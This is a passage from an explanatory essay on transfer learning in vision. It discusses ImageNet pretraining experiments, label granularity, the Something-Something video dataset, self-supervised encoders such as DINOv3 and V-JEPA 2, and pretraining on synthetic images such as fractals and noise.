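The gap between 58.3 and 41.3 makes pretraining look indispensable, but it depends on the baseline, which Huh and colleagues took from another group's work. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, examined that baseline much more carefully on COCO, a detection dataset with about 118,000 training pictures and 80 classes of object. They trained the same detector with and without ImageNet pretraining and varied how long it trained. These are their scores for a detector built on ResNet-50:

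| Training steps on COCO | From scratch | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Pretraining raised the score by 3.5 points on the short training schedule, which was normal at the time, but gave no improvement on the longest one. Earlier comparisons had often stopped training before the network without pretraining had finished learning.

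Kaiming He and colleagues justify giving the network trained from scratch three times as many steps on COCO by noting that the other network had already done a great deal of training on ImageNet. By a rough count from their figures, pretraining shows the network 1.28 million pictures 100 times at 224 × 224 pixels, or about 6.4 trillion pixels. Short fine-tuning adds 24 passes through COCO at 800 × 1,333 pixels, or about 3 trillion more. The network trained from scratch makes 72 passes through COCO and sees about 9.1 trillion pixels. The pixel totals are nearly equal, but the network trained from scratch sees far fewer pictures.

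Kaiming He and colleagues then reduced the amount of COCO training data. They tuned the training settings for the pretrained network and used the same settings for the network trained from scratch, a choice that favours pretraining.

| COCO training pictures | From scratch | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

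Training from scratch stops being competitive with pretraining when the COCO training set shrinks to somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. With 1,000 images, the network trained from scratch still learned to fit its training images but did badly on new ones. Choosing training settings specifically for it raised its score only to 5.4. Pretraining also scored higher on PASCAL VOC, by 82.7 to 77.6, although that training set had 15,000 images. Kaiming He and colleagues suspect that PASCAL VOC images are less useful for training a detector because they contain an average of 2.3 objects each, compared with about seven in COCO, and come from only 20 classes.

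Size alone did not cause overfitting. The team also trained a detector from scratch with a main network that needed about four times as much computation as ResNet-101, a larger version of ResNet-50. This detector showed no noticeable overfitting on the full COCO set and scored 50.9, slightly better than the same detector with pretraining.

These results show that ImageNet pretraining need not raise final accuracy when a team has plenty of labelled data and can train for a long time. The network can then learn edges, textures and much else from the target task. Pretraining still speeds up training and helps with small datasets. With 10,000 pictures, the two methods tied, but the pretrained network reached its best score after 60,000 steps, while the network trained from scratch needed 220,000. Many users can share one pretrained network, so each of them saves that time without repeating the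 pretraining.

These results also don't conflict with the fact that networks learn general features from ImageNet. In the experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, pretraining improved accuracy even with 645,000 target images, but the source and target tasks were two halves of the same classification problem. COCO involves locating objects, and ImageNet's labels don't include locations. The networks trained from scratch were slightly better when scoring required very accurate boxes, and they caught up with the pretrained networks sooner at locating people's joints.

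Kaiming He and colleagues conclude that ImageNet pretraining was largely a workaround for a shortage of target data and computing power, and that collecting target data may often be a better use of effort. This supports Ng's approach for valuable tasks. It doesn't help the grower much, because 300 photographs are far fewer than in the datasets where training from scratch matched pretraining.

### Cars, aircraft and pictures from outside the web

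In a broader comparison, Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 networks on 12 classification datasets. Fine-tuning a pretrained network beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations. ImageNet accuracy also correlated with average accuracy on the 12 datasets, at 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 for fine-tuning.

But pretraining did very little for two datasets. On one, which involves identifying the make, model and year of a car, the best network scored 92.7 per cent when trained from scratch and 93.3 with pretraining. On the other, which involves identifying the model of an aircraft, the scores were 88.8 and 89.0. ImageNet has more car pictures than the car dataset (12,455 against 8,144), so a lack of them cannot be the reason, but it sorts them into only 10 classes, while the car dataset has 196. Huh and colleagues found that networks trained on broad labels also learn finer distinctions,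 but this ability apparently has limits.

The advantage of pretraining on such tasks also shrank quickly as data increased. For aircraft, training from scratch caught up at 1,600 images, or 16 per class. COCO required far more, which is a reason not to treat any of these numbers as a general threshold. With the smallest training sets, which had 47 to 800 images in total, a linear classifier on frozen features matched or beat fine-tuning. Pretrained networks still trained faster. Across the datasets, they needed on average one-seventeenth as many steps as networks trained from scratch to get near their best accuracy.

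For frozen features, the high correlation appeared only when Kornblith and colleagues retrained all the networks with the same settings. It disappeared with the versions available for download. Some common training techniques had changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point while making the features much worse for other tasks. The loss on those tasks was about as large as the gap between the best and worst networks in the study. Developers who check only accuracy on the source task can therefore make a network's features less useful for other tasks without noticing.

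The pictures in all 12 datasets also came from the web, as ImageNet's did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt chose six datasets that specialists had collected for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 ImageNet networks on each and, for those with ImageNet accuracy above 70 per cent, calculated how much the target score rose with that accuracy.

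| Dataset | Gain per 10 points of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 1.1 |
| Skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Eye disease in retinal photographs | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

On four of the six datasets, years of progress on ImageNet had brought almost no improvement. Nearly every network scored above 98.5 per cent on the satellite dataset, which left little to gain. The eye disease dataset still had room for improvement. The winner of a public competition on it scored much higher than the networks in the study, and varying the colours and shapes of the training pictures gained three points on a 100-point scale. Visual resemblance to ImageNet did not predict which datasets would benefit. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet photographs but benefited most, while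 photographs of leaves barely benefited. The number of parameters in a network was also a poor predictor of its score.

Fang and colleagues found that a better ImageNet classifier is not necessarily a better starting point for these tasks. They compared pretrained networks with one another, so their results do not show that pretraining was useless. Changing the pretraining data sometimes helped more. The team tested CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web. Among networks of the same design, CLIP's training data improved results for camera traps, proteins and cassava.

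### Frozen features without labels

Since then, developers have largely stopped using ImageNet's labels to train general image features. A leading example is DINOv3, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, describe in a paper of the same name. Its largest version has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained without labels or captions. The network learns to produce matching outputs for large and small crops of the same picture, and to predict the features of hidden patches.

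In August 2025, DINOv3 matched or narrowly beat the best specialist systems on several standard tasks with all its parameters frozen. On COCO object detection it scored 66.1, compared with 66.0 for the best competitor, which had fine-tuned its whole network. On ADE20k, which requires assigning every pixel to one of 150 categories, it tied with the best fine-tuned system at 63.0. It also set records on nine of the ten reported scores for estimating depth from a single photograph.

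These results relied on large read-outs trained on labelled data. The detector on top of DINOv3 had 100 million trainable parameters and was trained on a big labelled detection dataset before COCO. The read-out for ADE20k had 927 million and was trained on three labelled datasets. So the features were general, but the finished systems needed a great deal of task-specific training. A linear read-out is a better test of the features themselves. For 150 categories and 4,096 features, it needs only about 0.6 million parameters, and it scored 55.9 on ADE20k, so most of what the full system could do was already easy to read from the frozen features.

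DINOv3 learned only from still pictures, but it could track objects through video without a trained read-out. Siméoni and colleagues gave the system the outlines of the objects in the first frame, and a simple procedure carried the labels forward by matching patches with similar features. DINOv3 scored 83.3 on a standard test, against 76.6 for its predecessor, DINOv2. This is good evidence that a low-level capability formed as a by-product. Recognising actions that depend on motion was harder. Even with a trained read-out, DINOv3 reached 70.1 per cent on a dataset of everyday actions, while a model pretrained on video reached 73.8.

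DINOv3's developers trained it without labels, but they had later tasks in mind when they chose its training pictures. They began with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts and selected 1.7 billion to cover visual concepts evenly. They added pictures resembling those in datasets relevant to later tasks, as well as several public research datasets. In 10 per cent of training steps, they used only ImageNet pictures, without their labels. In shorter trial runs, accuracy on a test of plant and animal species was 70.1 per cent with unselected pictures and 87.0 per cent with this mixture. The gain on ImageNet was smaller, from 84.8 to 87.2 per cent. Because the team chose the mixture partly for its scores on such tests, DINOv3 is a weaker example of unplanned ability than the absence of labels suggests.

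One useful by-product also began to disappear during training. After about 200,000 steps, the network continued to get better at classifying whole pictures, but its features became worse for outlining objects. Patches that had nothing to do with each other started to look alike. The team's remedy compares the current network with an earlier snapshot of itself. Let each row of a matrix X hold the features of one patch, scaled to length one. Then XXᵀ lists how similar every patch is to every other. The extra training term is

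‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

where S is the current network and G the snapshot. The term penalises changes in the pattern of similarities but leaves the features themselves free to change. It repaired the damage within about 10,000 steps. Good features for outlining objects had first emerged as a by-product, and preserving them became an explicit aim of training.

Researchers with little data now use such networks much as they once used AlexNet. *DWFF-Net* (2025), a system for identifying habitats on farmland from remote-sensing images, keeps DINOv3 frozen to save memory and reduce overfitting on a small dataset. *A Patch is More Than a Token* (October 2026) also uses four frozen versions of DINOv3, with read-outs kept simple so that they could not learn elaborate solutions of their own. Fang and colleagues' concern about pictures from outside the web remains, however. The DINOv3 team applied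 the same training method to satellite images instead of relying only on features learned from Instagram.

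## Learning to see by captioning everyday actions

ImageNet's labels name what is in a still picture, so a network can learn to predict them without seeing anything move. Memisevic and his colleagues at the company Twenty Billion Neurons built a source task from video instead. Their dataset, Something-Something, consists of short clips of people handling everyday objects, each with a phrase that describes the action. Memisevic hoped that object detection and tracking would emerge from this task.

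### Writing the labels before filming the videos

Most video datasets begin with existing footage, which people then label. For *The “something something” video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) instead wrote 174 templates, such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", and paid crowd workers to act them out. A worker picked a template, chose the objects, filmed a clip of two to six seconds and typed in what the objects were. The first version had 108,499 clips, and no worker's clips appeared in both the training set and the test set.

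Letting workers choose the objects also solved a sampling problem. Thousands of objects and 174 actions make far too many combinations to film, and most are absurd, such as moving an elephant on a table. Workers chose combinations they could act out at home.

In many older action datasets, a single frame is enough to identify the action. A green field suggests football, so a network can score well without learning anything about movement. Letting contributors choose their own objects weakens this shortcut, because a cup can appear in almost any action. But a network could still use other clues, such as hand position, overall speed of movement or camera shake.

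Goyal and colleagues therefore grouped the templates for nearly identical actions and encouraged workers to film several actions from a group with the same object. In one group, people poke something so lightly that it hardly moves, hard enough to move it slightly, or hard enough to make it fall over. The finger moves in much the same way each time, so the network has to detect what happens to the object.

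Other groups pair an action with a pretended version of it. For example, someone puts a pen behind a cup, or makes the same movement but takes the pen away again. To distinguish the two, a network must infer whether the pen stayed behind the cup, even if the cup hides it.

Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Task Granularity for Transfer Learning*, tested how well actions in the dataset's second version could be recognised from still frames. They trained small classifiers on features from two networks pretrained on ImageNet. From the middle frame alone, the classifiers chose the right one of 174 actions in about 13 per cent of clips, compared with 0.6 per cent for random guessing, so stills contain some clues. Averaging the predictions for 48 frames gave 17 to 18 per cent. Feeding the same features in order to a recurrent network, which can combine information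 over time, gave 29 to 32 per cent, which shows that the order of events matters a great deal.

### One encoder for categories and captions

The second version has 220,847 clips and labels them at several levels of detail. The table shows the labels for one clip.

| Level | Size | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Action group | 50 groups | Holding [something] |
| Action category | 174 categories | Holding [something] in front of [something] |
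| Simplified caption | 2,055 different words | Holding cap in front of shirt |
| Full caption | 2,880 different words | Holding a blue plastic cap in front of a men short sleeve shirt |

Researchers call this level of detail label granularity. To study its effect, Mahdisoltani and colleagues, who included Memisevic, built a network with one encoder and two outputs. The encoder contains two convolutional networks, one for single frames and one for short stretches of video, and a recurrent network that combines their results into a list of numbers, h. From h, a classifier predicts the action category. A second recurrent network uses h to write a caption one word at a time, taking into account the words so far. The training error is a weighted sum:

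loss = λ · loss_classification + (1 − λ) · loss_captioning

The classification loss is low when the network gives the correct category a high probability. The captioning loss sums the same kind of penalty over the words of the caption. The network learns only categories at λ = 1 and only captions at λ = 0. In between, both losses train the shared encoder. The team started at λ = 1 and gradually lowered it to 0.1, which worked well in rough trials.

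The clearest result involves only groups and categories. A network trained on the 50 groups put 57.6 per cent of test clips in the right group. A network of the same design, trained on the same videos but with the 174 categories, chose the right group for 62.5 per cent of clips when the team added up its probabilities for all the categories in each group. Training on finer distinctions therefore gave better results on the coarse task than training on that task directly.

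The team also tried the reverse, freezing the network trained on groups and fitting a linear classifier for the 174 categories to its features. The classifier scored 41.7 per cent, compared with 50.4 per cent for the network trained on categories from the start. Always choosing the most common category in the predicted group would have scored 23.8 per cent, so the frozen features contained a good deal of detail that was not needed to predict the groups.

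Captions helped much less. Adding simplified captions to the training raised category accuracy from 50.4 to 51.4 per cent, and adding full captions raised it only to 50.6 per cent. An encoder trained on simplified captions alone reached only 39.8 per cent with a linear classifier on its frozen features. This was slightly below the encoder trained only on the 50 groups, even though every caption states the action.

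Goyal and colleagues had warned that natural language gives a weaker training signal than a class label. One likely reason is that the network can predict many words in a caption from the words before them, using little information from the video. Another is the variety of objects. Even after the team replaced rare words with "something", about 30,000 different object descriptions remained, and much of the training may have gone into naming objects.

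The best networks wrote captions that were often sensible but rarely exact. The network with an even split between its two convolutional parts matched the simplified caption word for word in 8.6 per cent of clips, while predicting the category and filling in its most common object would have matched 5.7 per cent. For full captions the figures were 3.8 and 3.2 per cent respectively. Exact matching is a strict measure, since it counts "Piling coins up" as wrong when the worker wrote "Stacking 4 coins". Still, the small gap on full captions suggests that the network had learned little about describing particular objects.

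### A transfer test in the kitchen

To test whether fine-grained labels also help with a new dataset, Mahdisoltani and colleagues introduced 20bn-kitchenware, which has 390 clips of about four seconds. In each, someone uses a fork, spoon, knife or pair of tongs, pretends to use it, or tries to use it and fails. The four utensils and three kinds of action give 12 classes, and a 13th covers anything else. Some clips contain a distraction, such as a spoon holding an egg while the person is using tongs.

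The team froze each pretrained encoder and trained a small network on its features, using one, five or ten clips per class. The encoders trained on Something-Something beat one trained on ImageNet and one trained on Kinetics, a large dataset of human activities. Among the Something-Something encoders, finer labels generally gave better results, though the encoder trained on captions alone was again an exception. Joint training on categories and full captions gave the best results.

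This is weaker evidence for general visual skill than it may seem. The team designed the kitchen clips to resemble the source data, which already included pretended actions, so the encoders had already been trained on much of what the test required. The ImageNet and Kinetics networks differed in design as well as training data, so their lower scores are little evidence of the value of captions. Comparing the Something-Something encoders with one another is fairer, because they were trained on the same videos. But only 260 clips were left for validation and testing combined, and the team reports no baseline trained from scratch on the 130 training clips.

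### When finer labels help

The gain from fine labels seems at odds with Huh and colleagues' ImageNet study, in which pretraining on 127 broad classes gave 84 per cent of the benefit of 1,000 narrower ones for object detection. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested the question on a larger scale with ImageNet-21k, which has 21,843 classes and about ten times as many pictures as the usual ImageNet. They merged the classes to different degrees, pretrained a network on each version, and fine-tuned each network on the usual 1,000 classes.

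| Classes in pretraining | Accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.5 |
| 5,995 | 81.3 |
| 2,281 | 80.3 |
| 519 | 77.5 |
| 160 | 75.5 |
| 38 | 72.8 |
| No pretraining on ImageNet-21k | 77.9 |

Here, pretraining with 160 broad classes gave worse results than no pretraining, even though the network had seen more pictures.

The results are easier to reconcile if we compare the source labels with the distinctions the target task requires. Huh and colleagues' 127 broad classes still outnumbered the 20 kinds of object in their detection task, whereas the 160 classes in this table were much coarser than the 1,000 target classes. The video results and Kornblith and colleagues' car dataset fit the same pattern. In the video tests, source labels finer than the target added 4.9 points on 50 groups, while coarser ones lowered the score by 8.7 points on 174 categories. On the car dataset,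 ImageNet's ten classes of car helped little in telling 196 models apart.

Gains are smaller when labels become much more detailed than the target task's. In the table, increasing the classes from 2,281 to 21,843 added 2.3 points, and Huh and colleagues' extra classes brought a similarly small gain. These are only a few experiments with different networks and scores, so they do not establish a general rule for choosing the number of labels.

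Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) later offered a mathematical explanation in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* Suppose a network has to separate cats from dogs. Almost all cat pictures show features common to cats, such as the shape of the ears, but each breed also has features of its own. If k breeds are equally common, each breed's features appear in only 1/k of the cat pictures.

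1. With only the labels "cat" and "dog", the common features appear about k times as often as those of any one breed. The parts of the network that detect them therefore grow about k times as fast.
2. The common features are soon enough to label nearly all the training pictures. The training error falls almost to zero, and there is little left to drive further learning.
3. The network's response to breed features is by then at most of the order of log(d)/k, where d is the number of values that describe a patch of the picture. In the setting of the proof, this shrinks towards zero as d grows.
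4. Faced with a close-up of fur and no visible ears, the network often fails.
5. If the labels name breeds, the breed features appear as regularly within each class as the common ones. The network learns both, and can recognise the close-up.

The proof covers a two-layer network trained only on pictures with clear common features, and it assumes error-free labels. It is best read as describing one way fine labels can help. The same mechanism could work for videos. A network may be able to identify a "putting" action just from a hand moving towards a table, but to tell real actions from pretended ones, it has to learn what happened to the object.

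Both papers also describe experiments in which finer labels failed to help. The task was to sort photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of living things, into 11 broad classes. Biologically based subclasses improved accuracy up to a point, after which the error rose again. Giving every picture its own label was very harmful, and random subclasses were the worst of the alternatives. The team also had a program create subclasses by grouping similar pictures, which worked better when it grouped them within each broad class than when it ignored class boundaries. Hong and colleagues conclude that fine labels should be consistent, match the distinctions that matter in the target task, and each have enough examples.

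Something-Something's categories meet these conditions well. Workers filmed each clip to fit a fixed template, and the training set has about 970 clips per category. The dataset's captions meet them less well, because many of the 30,000 object descriptions occur only a few times. This may partly explain why the most detailed labels were poor training material by themselves.

### Whether detection and tracking emerge

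Mahdisoltani and colleagues suggest that fine captions "may provide 'just enough' localization and tracking capability" for many tasks, and that developers could then avoid using computing power to train these skills separately. They report no measurement of either skill, and better accuracy from finer labels does not establish that a network can locate or follow objects.

Their evidence is a set of heat maps made with Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an input that contributed most to a chosen output. When the network generated "Moving toy closer to toy", the map for "moving" highlighted the gap between the toys, and the map for "closer" highlighted both toys. In a clip of someone pretending to pick up a computer mouse, the map for "up" highlighted the movement of the hand. These maps show that the network used relevant regions in a few selected clips, but not whether it distinguished the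 two toys over time or would have found them if they had looked different.

In *Something-Else*, Materzynska, Xiao and colleagues (2019) devised a test for whether networks recognise actions independently of the objects involved. They divided common objects and actions into two sets each. In training, each set of actions appears with only one set of objects, and the test swaps the pairings. For example, a network might learn from clips of people picking up cups and covering books, then have to recognise people picking up books and covering cups.

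I3D, a leading video network at the time, scored 61.7 per cent when the team split the same pool of clips at random, but 46.8 per cent on new combinations of actions and objects. It had evidently used the objects to help identify the actions, even though the workers had been free to choose the objects.

The team compared I3D with a network called STIN, which sees no pixels. Its input is the position and size of a rectangle around each hand and object in every frame, with the rectangles for the same object linked over time. In effect, it gets detection and tracking for free. These are the scores on new combinations:

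| Network | Rectangles drawn by people | Rectangles from a detector |
|---|---|---|
| STIN, with hands marked as hands | 51.3 | 36.7 |
| I3D alone | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| I3D combined with the full STIN | 58.1 | 51.5 |

Adding correct object positions raised I3D's score by 11.3 points, which suggests that I3D had not already learned to follow objects accurately. When the positions came from an automatic detector and tracker, the gain was 4.7 points, and STIN alone did much worse than I3D. I3D's learned features were therefore more useful than an imperfect explicit tracker, but far from a substitute for knowing where the objects were.

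The drop on new combinations probably overstates I3D's reliance on appearance. A basic version of STIN, which was given no information about what the objects looked like, also fell from 54.0 to 47.1 per cent with hand-drawn rectangles. People may handle a book differently from a cup, which would make new combinations harder for any system.

Another experiment is closer to the transfer that Memisevic has in mind. The team trained the networks on 88 actions, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on five clips of each of 86 new actions. The full STIN, which was given explicit positions as hand-drawn rectangles, scored 70.2 per cent on the original actions, below I3D's 73.6. But what it had learned carried over better to the new actions, where it scored 27.7 per cent to I3D's 21.8.

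I3D learned from category labels, so captions could still teach tracking better. But in later results, explicit positions continued to help on *Something-Else*, and *Modelling Spatio-Temporal Interactions For Compositional Action Recognition* (2023) reports a new best score for a system that takes the coordinates of hands and objects as input.

### Training the low-level skills directly

Memisevic's own group, by then at Qualcomm AI Research, also turned to explicit training. In *Look, Remember and Reason*, Bhattacharyya, Panchal and colleagues (2023) connected a video encoder to a small pretrained language model with 125 million parameters, or 350 million for one of their tests. They argue that many questions about videos depend on low-level capabilities such as detecting an object, tracking it, and recognising it when it reappears. They trained the model directly on these intermediate skills,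 which the approach in the 2018 paper was meant to avoid.

At random moments during training, usually after 30 per cent of the frames, a special prompt made the model list the objects as text. Depending on the dataset, it had to state each object's type or position and give the object an identity number that stayed the same across frames. The model did not need to produce these lists when it later answered questions, so any benefit had to come from what it had learned.

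The team then trained the same model without the extra tasks.

| Dataset and task | With low-level training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Else: recognise actions with new object combinations | 62.0 | 50.1 |
| ACRE: work out which objects switch on a machine | 98.2 | 38.1 |
| CATER: locate a hidden object, fixed camera | 84.1 | 68.5 |
| CATER: the same with a moving camera | 80.4 | 62.7 |
| STAR: answer questions about everyday scenes | 70.5 | 48.2 |

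ACRE depends on recognising the same object across several scenes. Without training in this, the model did no better than OpenFlamingo, a general model for pictures and text, which scored 38.2. In CATER, cones cover the target object and may then slide around with it inside, so a model that loses track of the right cone cannot recover the answer.

These results are strong evidence that training on the final answers alone does not produce adequate tracking in a model of this size with this much data, though they do not prove that it never could. The extra tasks gave the model more information, because they included correct positions from an outside source. The team did not report whether a much larger model would need these tasks. With the low-level training, a language model ten times as large scored about the same on Something-Else, at 61.3 per cent.

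Tests of DINOv3 showed that a model can nevertheless learn to track without tracking labels. The captioning studies did not include a comparable test, so the claim that detection and tracking emerge from captioning remains mostly speculative, supported by indirect evidence.

### Video encoders that learn without captions

In 2017, Goyal and colleagues preferred labelled video to the main alternative, training networks to predict what comes next. Prediction needs no labels, but it had not yet worked well, partly because a network that predicts raw pixels has to account for every visible detail. They mentioned that networks could predict more abstract features instead.

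Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, took this approach at Meta, with more than a million hours of video and an encoder of up to a billion parameters. Training hides parts of a clip and works as follows:

1. The encoder E turns the visible part of the clip, x, into features.
2. A second network, the predictor P, estimates the features of the hidden parts from E(x) and a marker Δ for their positions.
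3. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, Ē, computes the features of the complete clip, y.
4. Training adjusts E and P to reduce the difference between the two at the hidden positions:

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

The copy Ē is an average of recent versions of E, and training does not adjust it directly. This prevents the useless solution in which the encoder gives every clip the same features. Because the target is a set of features, the network can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass, and capture things like the path of a moving object.

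The team froze several encoders and trained the same kind of four-layer read-out on each. Something-Something tests recognition of movement, while appearance is often enough to do well on Kinetics and ImageNet.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Something-Something | Kinetics | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Mainly video, no text | 77.3 | 87.3 | 85.1 |
| InternVideo2 | Mainly video with text | 69.7 | 89.4 | 85.8 |
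| Perception Encoder | Pictures with text | 55.4 | 88.5 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures, no text | 50.7 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Pictures with text | 49.9 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

Text helped most with recognising appearance. On Something-Something, the largest gap is between encoders that learned from video and those that learned from pictures, with or without text. V-JEPA 2 also beat InternVideo2 by several points, even with the 75.3 it scored at a lower resolution. Assran and colleagues caution that the encoders learned from different data, so the table compares whole systems and cannot isolate the effect of captions. It does show that an encoder can become very good at recognising these actions without learning from captions.

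However, the model's pretraining data included 168,000 Something-Something clips without their labels. These clips made up less than 1 per cent of the collection, but the team sampled them about seven times as often as that share would imply, so they accounted for 5.6 per cent of training examples. The team also selected YouTube scenes that resembled clips from four datasets, including Something-Something. The read-out then learned from the labelled clips. The ability to recognise movement formed without action labels, but the team prepared the training data with this kind of test in mind.

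The team also used V-JEPA 2 for robotics, which is further from its pretraining. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video and the robot's movements. Given a picture of the goal, the system could plan how a robot arm should pick up an object and put it down. It worked in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, and without rewards for completing the task. The new predictor still had to learn what a robot's movements do, so the by-product of pretraining is the visual understanding that let it learn this from so little data.

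Later scores on Something-Something have risen only slightly. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.7 per cent. Differences this small between papers mean little, because results depend strongly on the test procedure. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), a separate comparison, gives 71.8 for V-JEPA 2.1 and 70.1 for V-JEPA 2. It gives 29.9 for another encoder, VideoPrism, for which Assran and colleagues quote a published score of 68.5. These scores come from the ordinary division of the dataset, where familiar actions can appear with familiar objects, so they do not replace the test on new combinations.

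### What captions do now

Captions are still a common source task, but in systems built on encoders like V-JEPA 2, they instead teach a language model to use features that the encoder already has. Assran and colleagues first trained a small connecting network on picture captions, then trained the larger system on questions about pictures and finally on video captions and questions. The full version used 88.5 million examples.

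In a smaller trial with 18 million examples, only the frozen encoder changed, while the language model and training data stayed the same. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3 on seven tests of video understanding, compared with 49.1 for Perception Encoder and 48.1 for SigLIP 2, both of which had learned from text. Learning the visual features therefore did not require captions, even when the final system had to answer in words.

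They may also fail to teach the system to use those features. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, trained a language model on captions and questions with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. They tested it on 540 items about relative speed, each with three possible answers, and traced the information through the system:

- A linear read-out of the encoder's features was right in 86.7 per cent of cases.
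- After the network that connects the encoder to the language model, a linear read-out still scored 83.5.
- At the point in the language model where the answer forms, a read-out scored 47 to 54.
- The model's actual answers were right in 33.7 per cent of cases, which is chance.

The model gave the same answer to a clip and a version with altered timing 89 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the captions, which usually name a few attributes that the model can often get right from a single frame. The model can lower its training error by finding those attributes, and training doesn't require it to use the information about speed.

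Their remedy resembles the pretended actions of Something-Something. A program plays a clip backwards, mirrors it or changes its speed, and asks the same question about both versions. If someone opens a rice cooker in the original, the reversed clip shows it closing. The scene and the objects are the same, so the model can identify the correct answer only from what changed. Such examples made up about 6 per cent of training, and many came from Something-Something's videos.

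With this addition, the same encoder and language model answered 92.8 per cent of the speed items correctly. This is a trained skill, since the extra examples included questions of the same kind with other speed ratios. But the model also gained 62.9 points on speed questions from TOMATO, an independent test with natural videos and a different format. Accuracy also depended on the encoder. With SigLIP, which processes each frame separately, the same extra examples raised it to only 34.8 per cent at the same stage of training and 55.7 per cent by the end, compared with a final 98.7 per cent for the V-JEPA version.

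## Pretraining on artificial data with no natural content

V-JEPA 2's pretraining videos included clips from a dataset later used to test it, and almost any large collection of natural data may overlap with a model's tests in a similar way. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating all the pretraining data with a program. If pretraining on fractals or strings of brackets improves a network's ability to recognise birds or predict English, hidden examples of birds or English can't explain the improvement.

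### Why noise needs structure

The simplest such program would choose every pixel at random. If each pixel independently takes one of 256 values with equal probability, the rest of the picture gives no information about a missing pixel, and the best prediction is a probability of 1/256 for each value. Each pixel then carries log₂ 256 = 8 bits of uncertainty, which training cannot reduce.

Pretraining on random data can even make a model worse. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings before training them on English. These models predicted English worse than models trained without the random strings.

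*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) explains that random noise contains as much information as possible but has no structure. Passing the noise through a computation cannot add information, but it can add structure. In a textbook analogy that Bloem uses, a monkey hitting keys at random will produce the works of Shakespeare sooner at a computer than at a typewriter, because at the computer it only has to hit on a program that prints them.

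In Bloem's example, the computation is a series of neural networks with random parameters. Passing random characters through them produces strings in which some characters and patterns recur. The common characters differ from string to string, so memorising them doesn't help a model trained on many strings. But a character that is common at the start of a string is usually common at the end too, as in English.

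### Dead leaves, fractals and an untrained generator

Memisevic makes the same point about images, citing Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, who compared many programs for making them. Four of their main image sets were:

- **Dead leaves.** The program places circles, triangles and rectangles of random size at random positions until they cover the canvas.
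- **Shaped noise.** The program adjusts random noise so that the strength of a pattern with horizontal frequency f_x and vertical frequency f_y follows 1/(|f_x|^a + |f_y|^b), with a and b drawn at random. Coarse patterns are then stronger than fine ones, as in photographs. The program also adjusts the colours and the responses to edge-like filters.
- **An untrained generator.** StyleGAN is a network that people normally train to produce realistic pictures. The team gave it random parameters instead, and modified it to produce streaks with clear orientations.
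- **Feature visualisations.** The program adjusts a noise picture until it strongly activates chosen units of a network that was itself trained on dead leaves.

They also tested FractalDB, a collection by Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*. A fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole, like a fern, and a short formula can draw one. The formula also supplies the label. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) writes the method as

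x = F(θ, s), y = θ

where F is the drawing formula, θ its numerical settings and s a random seed. The seed varies the picture x, and the network learns to tell which settings produced it, choosing from a fixed list. Nobody has to label anything. There are no copyrights to clear either, which *MoireDB* (2025) gives as a reason for firms to prefer such images to ImageNet.

Baradad and colleagues used a different training objective for all their image sets, including the fractals. They made two altered versions of each picture and trained a ResNet-50 to give similar outputs for both and different outputs for different pictures. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

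| Pretraining pictures | Accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 4.4 |
| Dead leaves | 20.0 |
| Fractals | 23.9 |
| Feature visualisations | 28.5 |
| Shaped noise | 35.3 |
| Untrained generator | 38.1 |
| All of these except fractals | 40.1 |
| Photographs of scenes | 55.6 |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5 |

The combined set closes 57 per cent of the gap between random parameters and pretraining on ImageNet photographs. It closes 70 per cent of the gap when the comparison is with scene photographs, which is fairer because they don't come from the same collection as the test pictures. The combined set contained four times as many pictures as each single set, so variety may not be the only reason it scored highest.

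Kataoka and colleagues report better results for fractals than Baradad and colleagues do. Their pretrained networks sometimes beat networks pretrained on ImageNet or on scenes. The two findings are compatible because Baradad and colleagues ignored the labels that come with the fractals and used frozen features instead of fine-tuning the network.

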